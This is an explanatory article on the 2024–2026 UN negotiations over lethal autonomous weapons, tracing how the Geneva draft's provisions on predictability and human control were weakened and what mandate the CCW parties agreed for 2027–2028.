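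Deciding how predictable a weapon must be is difficult because testing cannot rule out every error. The ICRC's working paper endorses a requirement for weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, but someone would still have to decide what is adequate for each use, such as a ship's gun at sea or a drone over a town.

The United States uses a similarly flexible word in its standard of "appropriate" human judgment, but wants each country to apply the standard under existing law. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates argue that the law already requires people to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. They also say that no single level of control suits all weapons, since a system defending against a drone attack may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. They add that fixed standards could put a country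 at a disadvantage against enemies that ignore them, and that commanders are accountable for the attacks they order even without such standards.

Accountability can encourage caution, but it doesn't give an operator any more time to stop a mistake. The argument about enemies is stronger. It applies particularly to national rules, which restrain only the country that makes them, whereas a treaty could in principle bind both sides. However, foreign inspectors would struggle to verify a limit that exists only in software. The article for the Lieber Institute is sympathetic to the flexibility of the American approach, but concludes that the approach needs minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions. It warns that the standard could become a formality without them.

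Russia also opposes new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate supported human control but said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

### How the Geneva text changed

Between 2024 and 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement in Geneva. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It would have states restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Under the draft, a weapon also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for instance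 by learning during the mission.

The draft's provision on intervention was weaker than it may seem. It said that states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so a weapon that nobody could stop would qualify if it had a working timer to disable it. Most of these measures were also things that states "should" do, rather than firm obligations.

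By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. The ICRC welcomed its requirements for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a statement to the experts on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged them to keep a passage on human judgment and control. That passage included a responsible chain of command, limits on each operation and a way to deactivate the weapon, and it allowed only people to change targets. Human Rights Watch also asked that the word "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control".

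The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had changed the passage on human judgment and control as a compromise between opposing views, and had clarified the disputed terms in the passage on predictability. He acknowledged that some delegations did not accept these as agreed legal terms, but many others considered the passage very important. Switzerland called the new draft a minimum and warned that further cuts could put the whole package at risk.

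The experts adopted their report by consensus at a session that began on 4 September and ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), further cuts in the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

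The order of the words about control also appears to have changed. In March, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", the Lieber Institute reports. By the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate referred to the text's phrase as "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript. In that order, "human" describes only the judgment, which leaves more room for automatic control. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

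Several safeguards seem to have survived in some form. Türkiye still referred to a clause on mission parameters. It also listed paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that use the word "must". In the July draft, that paragraph banned weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. The chair later told the preparatory meeting that the measures to reduce risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is close to requiring predictability but easier to satisfy, because engineers can understand that a recognition program becomes unreliable in snow without making it more reliable.

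According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also clarified that the text covers a weapon if the people planning the attack choose only a category of target and the weapon finds members of it, but not if they have identified a specific group of targets, such as one formation. This definition would clearly cover a drone sent to attack any fuel tank. It is unclear whether it would cover drones sent to attack an approved tank formation that has scattered before they arrive.

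### A mandate without a treaty

A News reports that 163 states backed a resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva the following month. They decide by consensus, so the size of a majority matters little. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

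The 128 parties gave their experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The mandate does not guarantee that the parties will reach any agreement.

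If those talks fail, supporters of a treaty could turn to the General Assembly, an option the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had identified before the conference, according to A News. Similarly, many governments considered the CCW's 1996 protocol too weak on anti-personnel mines and negotiated a complete ban outside the convention the following year. More than 160 countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they wanted the option of using mines to defend themselves against Russia.
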